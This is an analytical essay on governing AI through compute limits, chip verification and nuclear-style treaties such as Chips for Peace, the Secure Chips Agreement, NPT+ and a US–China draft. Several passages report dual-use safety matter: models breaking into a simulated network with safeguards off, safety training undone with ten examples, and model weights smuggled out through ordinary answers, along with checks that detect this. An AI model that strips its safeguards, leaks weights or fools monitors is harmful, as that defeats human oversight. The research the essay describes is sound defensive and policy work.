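These figures depend heavily on the rate of improvement. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses an older rule of thumb, that efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the large cluster would still need 17 days after one year. Another reason for caution is that many improvements help large runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a technique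 makes training 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup>. If much of the sixfold gain is of this kind, a developer who shrinks a run also loses part of the gain, and the times in the last column are too short.

Regulators can lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote of parliament. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving models a broad set of capability tests and lowering the threshold whenever a model matches an earlier one's performance with less computation.

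With sixfold progress each year, an annual review would leave the limit six times too high by the end of each year. But a threshold that started at 10<sup>26</sup> and kept pace would fall to 10<sup>24</sup> in about two and a half years. A run of that size costs less than $2 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford. States would have accepted restraint under a chip agreement in return for permitted uses, and the list of those uses would get shorter every year. NPT members have never faced this, since reactor fuel is as legal now as it was in 1970.

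### Frontier models below the line

The American threshold may already be too high. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) had cited a projection that about ten models would be at or above the threshold by 2026. SB 53 still covers a company that has trained even one larger model, but a rival could stay below the threshold and build models comparable to most of Anthropic's.

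The disclosure alarmed some people who favour compute agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it bad news for proposals that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that one of them took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that a developer with the newest methods would still need about 10<sup>26</sup> to match it. Even if Nesov is right, methods that became available within a single year cut the requirement by two thirds.

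A limit on run size touches little of a company's computation, as Anthropic's spending shows. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $175 million at the rental price assumed above, less than 2 percent of that total. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and other training.

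### What inference can do

Inference, or running a finished model, is mostly harmless, as limits on training runs assume. But a developer can now get frontier results by running a model for longer or in many copies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

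A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose each agent ran a trillion-parameter model and wrote 100 tokens a second without a break. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, and ignoring the text the agents read, the total is

10,000 × 316,800 seconds × 100 tokens × 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

That is less than 1 percent of 10<sup>26</sup>, and no training threshold would count any of it.

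Harmful uses can take far less computation. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help. The median cost for the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was $168. At $2.50 an hour, that would rent one chip for 67 hours, enough for about 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or a millionth of the American threshold. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real attack would be harder, but even one that cost a thousand times as much would use only about a thousandth of the threshold.

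An attacker who can modify a model can remove its safeguards cheaply. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a commercial model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. European rules treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines set the indicative threshold at a third of the original training compute, far more than training on ten examples requires.

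Defenders of training limits can reasonably reply that the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the ones that broke into the test network were copies of models first trained at great expense. A limit adopted early enough would have kept those models from existing. It controls how capable the next model is, and other rules can deal with what people do with the current ones. But this argument gets weaker each time a new model comes out, because a limit adopted in 2027 would leave everything trained before then in use.

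### Reinforcement learning

The legal line also depends on training and inference being separate activities, but reinforcement learning, which now follows the initial training on text, includes inference. The model first produces many attempts at a problem, which is inference. A program or another model then scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely.

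Suppose the model makes ten attempts of equal length and the developer trains it on the best one. By the usual rule of thumb, inference takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes 6. The ten attempts therefore take 20 operations for every 6 in the training step, so inference makes up 77 percent of the computation used to train the model this way.

Lawmakers have tried to deal with this by defining training computation broadly. SB 53 includes computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Kilpatrick Townsend, and the AI Act's preamble includes computation used to make synthetic training data. A company that keeps honest records can apply these definitions, but an inspector would find it harder, because a chatbot conversation that is ordinary inference today becomes part of a training run if the developer uses it to adjust the model next month.

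### Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use technology

A 2023 theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe helps explain why this is so awkward. Almost all technologies have both military and civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some of them. Vaynman and Volpe argue that success depends partly on distinguishability (how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones) and partly on integration (how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology).

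Low distinguishability forces states to inspect more closely to catch cheating. High integration makes close inspection dangerous, because an inspector checking one thing can learn about many others. A state can usually manage one of these problems, but when it faces both, it cannot accept the inspections it needs. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies since the sixteenth century, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time.

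| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements faced few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with limited inspection or none. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear materials. Some agreements, with intrusive inspection. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements. |

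The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Military and civilian uses are about as hard to tell apart in nuclear technology as in biotechnology, but nuclear technology has few uses. West Germany worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal its reactor secrets, but inspectors visiting a fuel plant would have learned little about its tanks or aircraft. On this theory, the IAEA can carry out inspections because nuclear energy is an isolated industry.

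Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to limit it to fail. A training cluster seems to belong there. They judge distinguishability by whether the two versions look different, are built differently and are deployed differently, and by how long conversion takes. Training and inference can use the same chips from the same factories, and conversion means changing the software. Only deployment offers much hope of telling them apart, since the largest training runs need tens of thousands of closely linked chips, while an operator can spread inference over many sites.

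Integration is also high. Daley lists what an inspector might learn while checking the size of a training run, including how fast a state can mobilise computing power, which buildings do national security work, and how a company organises its most valuable process. Daley still places large clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are big, use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers.

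Daley's placement seems more accurate if the aim is only to limit very large runs. AI as a whole has many uses, but few organisations train at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The evidence for the theory also applies only indirectly to chips, because Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data.

The history of rockets suggests that how easily dangerous technology can be told from harmless technology can change. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the talks failed because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites and warheads. The Americans wanted inspections to tell them apart, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads. American intelligence could tell the two apart, and the superpowers agreed on missile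 limits without inspectors.

Chip designers could try to create a similar separation on purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues list hardware changes that would fix which chips can connect to each other. A small fixed group could run a chatbot but would be poor at a large training run, so inspectors could learn something about its use from the equipment alone. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that such hardware is not ready, and millions of ordinary chips are already in use. Reinforcement learning also weakens the idea, because the many attempts it needs can run on small groups of chips with little communication between the groups. A growing share of training could therefore run on hardware meant for inference.

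### Checking what chips are doing

Scher and colleagues would start monitoring by finding out whether a chip is doing inference or training. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal that a large data centre exists, but an inspector needs data from inside it to know what it computes. Operators can also disguise one kind of work as another, so a method that sorts undisguised workloads correctly may fail when a state is trying to deceive inspectors.

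A safer approach is to have the operator declare its work and then check the declaration. *DiFR: Inference Verification Despite Nondeterminism* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, tests a way to do this for inference. The operator records which model answered each request and the random numbers it used. A verifier later reruns a sample of the requests on trusted equipment and compares the results. Because chips round numbers slightly differently, the two versions never match perfectly, so the method measures whether the differences are larger than rounding would explain.

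Karvonen and colleagues tried the test on operators who secretly substituted a cheaper, less precise version of the model. Given one honest answer and one substituted answer, the test would rank them correctly more than 99.9 percent of the time with 300 tokens of output. A variant that also compared the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens.

In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues used similar checks against an operator who smuggles out a model by hiding pieces of its weights in its ordinary answers. On a 30-billion-parameter model, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, they cut the information that could escape to less than 0.5 percent and slowed the theft more than 200-fold.

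These results are strong, but they address a narrower problem than an arms control inspector would face. They show whether a declared answer came from the declared model, but not whether the chips had time left over for other work. An inspector would also need a reliable record of how busy every chip had been.

Nor does an inspector need to check every chip. If a secret run occupies a fraction f of a country's registered chips and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one that is taking part is

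1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

Inspectors need 300 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a run that uses 1 percent of the chips, and about 3,000 if it uses 0.1 percent. These figures assume that the register is complete and that every check gives the right result. Algorithmic efficiency makes inspectors' work harder, since a run that needs a sixth of the chips takes six times as many checks to find.

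If a test wrongly flags one harmless job in a thousand, and a country's data centres run a million jobs a day, inspectors would also get about a thousand false alarms a day. They would have to ignore most of them or ask for more access each time.

Daley expects each such request to lead to more. A state that fears espionage limits what inspectors can see. The other side then has more doubts, and politicians who dislike the agreement use these to demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of espionage. Better AI tools for analysing data could make this worse, because they also extract more secrets from what inspectors collect. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley treats both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year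 did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Daley proposes designing monitoring to reveal whether a state complied and as little else as possible, and having both sides test it together before negotiators take firm positions. Recent work has measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks. Daley writes that it is still "conjecture" whether this would hold up against a determined government.

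### Four places to draw the line

A training threshold is one way to separate permitted compute from forbidden compute. The main alternatives limit the chip, the finished model's capability or how the model is used.

| What the rule limits | When someone can check it | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Before sale | Large numbers of weaker chips |
| Training run | Before and during training | More efficient training, and heavy use of existing models |
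| Model capability | During and after training | Abilities that the tests miss, and later modifications |
| End use | Usually after the event | Harm that comes too quickly to stop |

The best argument for a chip limit is that it requires no inspector in anyone's data centre. A few companies make the chips, and a laboratory can measure their speed before they leave the factory. The limit requires little of the buyer and, like American export controls, works even when the two governments distrust each other. But it applies to a chip regardless of how the chip will be used.

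A limit on training runs has the advantage of timing. A large run needs chips, power and weeks of coordinated work, so there is something to notice before the new model exists. Most people who use AI never train anything and would hardly be aware of the rule. The limit could also cover more than single runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours restricting the total computation that companies spend on research, since researchers need it to test the ideas that make training more efficient. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

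labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

On that assumption, halving research compute would slow progress by 27 percent. Such a limit would directly slow the efficiency gains that undermine a fixed threshold, but someone would have to distinguish research from serving customers on the same chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute and that outside evaluators check the figures. A government that wanted to hide its research would be less likely to let evaluators in.

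Limits on capability directly address what people are worried about. They still work when training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model is over the limit however little computation it took. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions of the next token are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely ones. Each company would promise not to train a model below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

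Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. An inspector would also need access to the model, which is a company's most valuable secret. The developer could then train the model further after the inspection. Capability limits therefore look more practical between companies that publish their results than between rival governments.

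Rules about end use let everyone train and run whatever they like, and punish those who do harm with it. Vaynman and Volpe recommend something close to this for technologies in the dead zone, where they think states should manage behaviour rather than try to limit capabilities. States could observe an attack on a power grid without inspecting any data centre. This may be enough for limited harms that investigators can trace, and it avoids the burdens of the other three approaches. But the response comes only after the damage, so it is little use to anyone who fears an irreversible disaster. End-use promises also do little to justify selling chips to a rival whose military users are hard to identify, which is why American officials turned to limits on chip speed.

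## Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement: proposals that leave China outside

Wherever governments set the limit, they have to give other states a reason to respect it. Three proposals from 2024 would do this as the NPT does, by offering access to a technology that a few suppliers control. Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement would start with the United States and its allies and leave China out. The third, NPT+, would make China one of the few states that keep the dangerous capability, much as the NPT does.

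### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed an agreement loosely modelled on the NPT and Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. The United States and its democratic allies would form its core because together they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. Members would commit to regulating AI at home, sharing its benefits, and denying non-members the means to build it.

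The regulation would cover only frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Members would agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, and models without such capabilities would fall outside the agreement. A member would therefore give up rather little, mainly the freedom to let its companies build or release dangerous models and to attract investment with lax rules.

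States that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved inference capacity, help building their own AI capacity, and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to lead in defining these benefits. Some governments in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promises, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

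On paper this is firmer than Article IV of the NPT, whose duty to share technology is loosely worded. But Article IV also affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Chips for Peace has no equivalent. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe worries that a state could collect chips and model weights as its share of the benefits, then quit and keep them. Donors could avoid this by offering only access to models in their own data centres, which they could cut off. This is the safest option for donors, but it also leaves recipients most dependent on them, as Italy feared it would be on American reactor fuel in 1967.

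To keep non-members from catching up, members would co-ordinate export controls on chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. O'Keefe expects the arrangement to resemble COCOM at first, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War. COCOM offered those countries nothing in return for restraint, so an early Chips for Peace would be closer to an embargo than to the NPT.

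Chips for Peace has no counterpart to Article VI of the NPT, which requires negotiations on disarmament. It may have less need of one, because the same safety standards would bind the United States and the smallest member, whereas the NPT lets five states keep the weapons that the others renounce. But O'Keefe concedes that states may regulate their own AI projects less strictly, and thinks the plan works best while private companies do most frontier development. If American military laboratories did not have to meet the standards, the United States would in practice have a privilege like that of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states.

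### The Secure Chips Agreement and its four phases

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025) gives a more detailed plan. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and monitor whether states follow them. Parties to a Secure Chips Agreement would promise not to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. This copies the export condition in Article III of the NPT.

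To qualify, a state would have to require its AI developers to notify the government before a frontier training run, protect the model's weights from theft and let outsiders test the model. It would also have to accept the agency's monitoring, and perhaps eventually inspections of its data centres. In return it could buy the chips. The agreement would not cover ordinary chips, since the best AI chips are only about one in 400,000 of all chips.

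Belfield expects suppliers to reach the agreement in four phases:

1. **Registry.** Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report each transfer. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. **Chain of custody.** The records show who is responsible for each chip, so the last holder has to answer for a missing one. Auditors check a random sample.
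3. **Hardware features.** Manufacturers build controls into the chips, such as a way to verify where a chip is or to limit how many others it can work with.
4. **Conditional access.** Parties withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

Only the fourth and last phase contains anything like the NPT's exchange. The first three make existing export controls work better, and suppliers could stop there, with a tighter embargo and no duty to offer anyone access. Belfield presents this as an advantage because it lets governments postpone the decision. But a state deciding whether to co-operate early would have no assurance that the fourth phase would ever come.

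The third phase is technically the hardest. To verify a chip's location, a trusted computer sends it a puzzle that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 200 kilometres. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, though someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another device. Belfield also discusses remote enforcement, in which a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving a signed permit from another party.

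*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this and similar plans depend on tools that are not yet good enough for governance, including enforcement built into chips and ways to verify training without exposing secrets. Gomes thinks the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware is persuading people to adopt it, and suggests that development banks subsidise the first governed chips for health systems, schools and farm advice services in poorer countries. The subsidies might win over states with few chips of their own, but they would do little to persuade a state that suspects the controls were designed against it.

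### Belfield's supplier count and the plan's three risks

Belfield argues that chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods because fewer companies make them. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. These companies are also in the United States and allied countries, so the agreement would need only a few governments to start.

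The comparison somewhat overstates how much easier chips are to control than nuclear technology. The nuclear list includes equipment with ordinary industrial uses, which many companies make. A count of today's suppliers also doesn't measure how soon a new one could appear. In 2024, Belfield thought the concentration was unlikely to change for the foreseeable future. Two years later, Chinese chips had taken over China's domestic market, although Huawei was still producing far less computing power than Nvidia.

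One of three risks Belfield admits is that controls encourage people to get round them by smuggling chips, training models with less compute or building a rival supply chain. Belfield replies that export controls already create these incentives, that smuggling is fairly small, and that an independent Chinese supply is years if not decades away. The reply on smuggling now looks weak, since the best-known estimate for 2024 is 140,000 chips. Belfield also says the plan would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved enough to weaken the link between compute and capability. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations suggests that this has begun to happen.

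The plan also risks creating a hierarchy among states. Belfield expects large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE to resent the conditions, as many states resent the NPT, and has no real answer. The plan is at least fairer than the AI Diffusion Rule, which set no criteria for joining its most favoured group, because any state that met the agency's standards could in principle buy chips. The agency would also have the IAEA's double task of spreading a technology's benefits and policing its dangers. This is the plan's nearest equivalent to Article IV and, like Article IV, does not specify how much must be shared.

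The last risk is more tension with China. Belfield expects the agency to begin without China because of hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to American export controls, and Western fears of espionage. But Belfield thinks it would be unfair to call the agreement simply anti-Chinese. The export controls of 2024 denied China advanced chips whatever it did, so offering them in return for verified compliance was a real concession at the time. Since January 2026, however, the United States has been willing to license H200s for China without any safeguards on training, which is an easier route to advanced chips than the one Belfield proposes.

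### The allied project

That route looks narrower because Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and their leading companies train frontier models together. If the project went well, chipmakers could sell it their newest chips first, or even exclusively, and sell them to others only once the project had moved on to the next generation. Belfield writes that the project, like the Secure Chips Agreement, would "continue and deepen" the situation in which China cannot compete at the frontier.

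Belfield's plan would have to offer China only older chips in order to hold it back. Even if China complied fully, it would remain a generation behind for as long as the agreement worked. Other states would be behind too, but allies would help pay for the project and have some influence over it.

China might benefit in a different way, by learning what its rival was doing. Belfield suggests that the project could share redacted risk assessments and test results with adversaries, and might even let them inspect it. A training run would also be harder to hide in a joint project than in a purely American one, because the project would have to tell its own members about each run. This openness is the nearest thing in the plan to Article VI, though it would only open the leaders' work to some scrutiny, not require them to give anything up.

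Belfield's practical reason for the offer is that reassurance makes threats of sabotage or force less likely. A state that cannot win a race to advanced AI can make such threats, accept American dominance, or reach an agreement.

### NPT+

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), by contrast, doubt that great powers will accept close inspection of their own AI. They know of no clear case in which major powers limited the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. NPT+, the arrangement they describe, therefore leaves the leading powers largely free. It would ban the spread of the technology beyond a small club, set rules or informal norms for how club members use it, and compensate everyone else economically.

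Emery-Xu and colleagues mention China alongside the United States as a country whose AI infrastructure the regime would not need to limit aggressively. China would in effect be a recognised weapon state. The restrained states would give up far more than under the other plans, since they could not develop the most advanced AI at all. They would get money or other help, and could use the club's models over the internet. That access resembles the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which Article V of the NPT promised to states without nuclear weapons.

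| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | NPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a restrained state gives up | Dangerous models outside common standards | Unregulated or secret frontier training | Its own advanced AI |
| What it receives | A share of AI's benefits, and continued access to chips | Permission to import the best chips | Compensation and use of the club's models |
| Nearest thing to Article IV | Rich members' duty to contribute | The agency's task of spreading benefits | The compensation |
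| Nearest thing to Article VI | The same standards for every member | Possible scrutiny of the allied project | Norms of use within the club |
| China's place | Outside at first, with later membership left open | Outside the agency at first, with a route to chips | Inside the club |

The case for NPT+ is that it requires little of the states that could block it. Tracking goods between countries is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside them, and great powers like rules that protect their lead. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth state to acquire a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first does.

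Emery-Xu and colleagues expect excluded states to resent the burden and companies in the club to want to sell to them. They warn that members may also ignore violations by friendly states, as the United States did with Pakistan's nuclear programme. Restricting chips may be impossible if ordinary economies need the same ones as advanced AI. The club would also divide the world into haves and have-nots, which they think is probably unavoidable.

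Emery-Xu and colleagues think such a regime would work best if the danger levels off. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their arsenals because another warhead was worth little once each side could retaliate after an attack. If each advance in AI remains worth a large risk, a small club will keep taking that risk, only with fewer competitors. They conclude that it is too early to tell whether NPT+, verified limits on everyone or a single international monopoly is most feasible.

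### What China would gain over building its own chips

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, China could buy better chips, and more of them, than Huawei can currently make. It might also get some information about American training runs, which a domestic chip industry could never provide.

China would have to concede a lot to meet Belfield's condition, which applies to a state's whole system of AI regulation. It would have to allow monitoring of frontier training on Huawei chips as well as on imported ones. Nuclear suppliers have made a similar demand since 1992, and India never met it. Chip suppliers could instead follow the model of the waiver that nuclear suppliers gave India in 2008 and inspect only the data centres that use imported chips. But then China could serve civilian customers with American chips and save its own for military work. Critics raised the same objection about India's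 uranium.

China would also have to trust its suppliers. Belfield sees the fact that chips soon become outdated as a strength, because suppliers can punish a state by withholding the next generation, but this also gives buyers a reason to find another source. Remote enforcement would be worse for buyers, since foreigners could disable chips already installed. Chinese officials were already worried about a back door in the H20, and China has since turned down most of the H200s it could buy, even though those came with no limit on the size of training runs. It is hard to see why it would accept similar chips subject to inspection.

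O'Keefe is aware that China's exclusion may not last. If China succeeds in building an independent chip industry, Chips for Peace "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted", so O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. But China would value the offer of chips most while its own industry is weak, which is when the allies see least need to admit it. By the time they need China to join, it will be making its own chips and will accept little restraint in exchange for theirs.

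*Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a JOLT Digest commentary on O'Keefe's plan, proposes inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they do not share American values, because excluding them could produce a rival coalition. It also argues that the United States would gain from sharing its best technology, because doing so would stop China from making a similar offer first.

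China has already made proposals of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a new world AI organisation, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank. In September 2026 Liao Fan, who directs an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called in a state newspaper for rules centred on the United Nations and for help to poorer countries. According to ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026), Liao also condemned exclusive technology blocs built with "small yards and high fences". Belfield had used the same American metaphor to argue for the Secure Chips Agreement, calling it a high fence around a very small yard. The agreement's narrow scope reassures companies that make ordinary chips, but not a state that wants the advanced chips it restricts.

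The Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan is a warning about plans of this kind. The United States proposed the plan in 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) similarly argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal instead.

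American policy is not moving towards Belfield's plan either. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, Rhodium Group describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of chip controls, but considers a middle path more likely. Deals with China could include safeguards on training, but the H200 sales did not.

### The objection that AI is unlike nuclear technology

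Other critics reject the nuclear framework altogether. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University give three reasons:

- AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Most uses of AI will probably be commercial or, in armed forces, something other than weapons.
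- AI has no excludable input, meaning nothing that suppliers can keep from others as they can plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, Chinese companies can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
- AI's strategic value is continuous. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs.

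The lack of an input that suppliers can withhold matters most for chip agreements. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. They add that if freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have less reason to want restricted chips. They think export controls only delay the spread of AI capabilities, and would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

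O'Keefe had already conceded that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Both O'Keefe and Belfield respond by proposing to regulate only the frontier. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), supports that approach with conditions. It says a nuclear-style structure may suit AI that could do serious, widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, Vermeer suggests the rules for genetic engineering as a model. The low cost of the network attacks in the UK institute's tests suggests that some frontier abilities already fall into this second category once a model exists.

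Nuclear technology also lacked a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that states negotiated the line, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay. Iran's case supports this, but the negotiators of the 2015 deal could argue over enrichment levels and centrifuge numbers, which inspectors could then check.

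The objection about excludability exaggerates how much nuclear suppliers controlled. Horowitz and Kahn call nuclear inputs concentrated raw materials, but states make enriched uranium and plutonium in plants, and India, Pakistan and South Africa all built such plants despite the suppliers. Nuclear export controls did delay proliferation considerably, partly because the Soviet Union helped enforce them. A chip cartel that excludes China has the second-largest AI power working to break it, so the cartel argument is stronger against O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans than against NPT+.

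More and better AI chips are always useful to a state, so it keeps wanting to buy from suppliers. Unlike a bomb obtained in 1970, which would still be a bomb today, chips bought three years ago already leave their owner wanting better ones. The suppliers' leverage in Belfield's plan depends on this continuing demand. But it also means a restrained state never has enough chips, so its reasons to cheat do not fade.

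Participants at a February 2026 round table organised by the Federation of American Scientists also stressed that governments developed nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI (FAS, 2026). Emery-Xu and colleagues think this might make co-operation easier, because courts and regulators can punish companies in ways they cannot punish states. They add that governments may take over more AI development once they see how powerful the technology is.

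Critics of an "IAEA for AI" also say that governments don't agree enough about the danger. Belfield replies that tests of new models will provide the evidence. Such tests have provided some since 2024, but evidence that a model is dangerous can also make a government want it more.

### What the analogy is good for

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on different grounds, noting that researchers in the 43 works reviewed use it in several ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology.

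Researchers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, turned mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack the data centres involved. Researchers also learn from failures. Ord studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project, and concluded that a leading AI project could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the end. The radical plans of the 1940s also make it easier to discuss equally radical ones now. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for instance, revive the idea of an international monopoly.

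This is a good response to anyone who thinks researchers should stop studying nuclear history, but it is less useful for judging whether nuclear-style policies would work. Hatz included only works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory. The review therefore shows how researchers use the comparison but not how often it misleads them. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that nuclear history is a single case.

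O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans depend on the nuclear exchange itself working for chips. States would have to want foreign chips enough to accept limits and monitoring, as many once accepted safeguards in exchange for foreign reactors. The United Arab Emirates might well accept those terms, but China, whose restraint would matter most, probably would not.

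## US–China treaty drafts and talks, 2025–2026: China as joint leader

Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement would start without China, and NPT+ would let both China and the United States keep developing AI. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would put the two countries jointly in charge and require both to stop. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction, and that the halt might have to last for decades.

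They did not think either government was worried enough to sign. But they wrote a full text, with articles on chips, inspection and withdrawal, which shows what joint leadership would require of China.

### What the draft would limit

The central limits are on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
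| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model | Banned above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

Training DeepSeek's 2024 model V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the ban would already cover it. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The AI draft is less strict in one respect, because owners could keep using models they had already trained. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above the limit, many free to download.

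For a training run in the middle band, the developer would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and use only methods from an approved list. The draft also has an equivalent of the NPT's peaceful uses. The agreement could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and running existing chatbots would stay legal.

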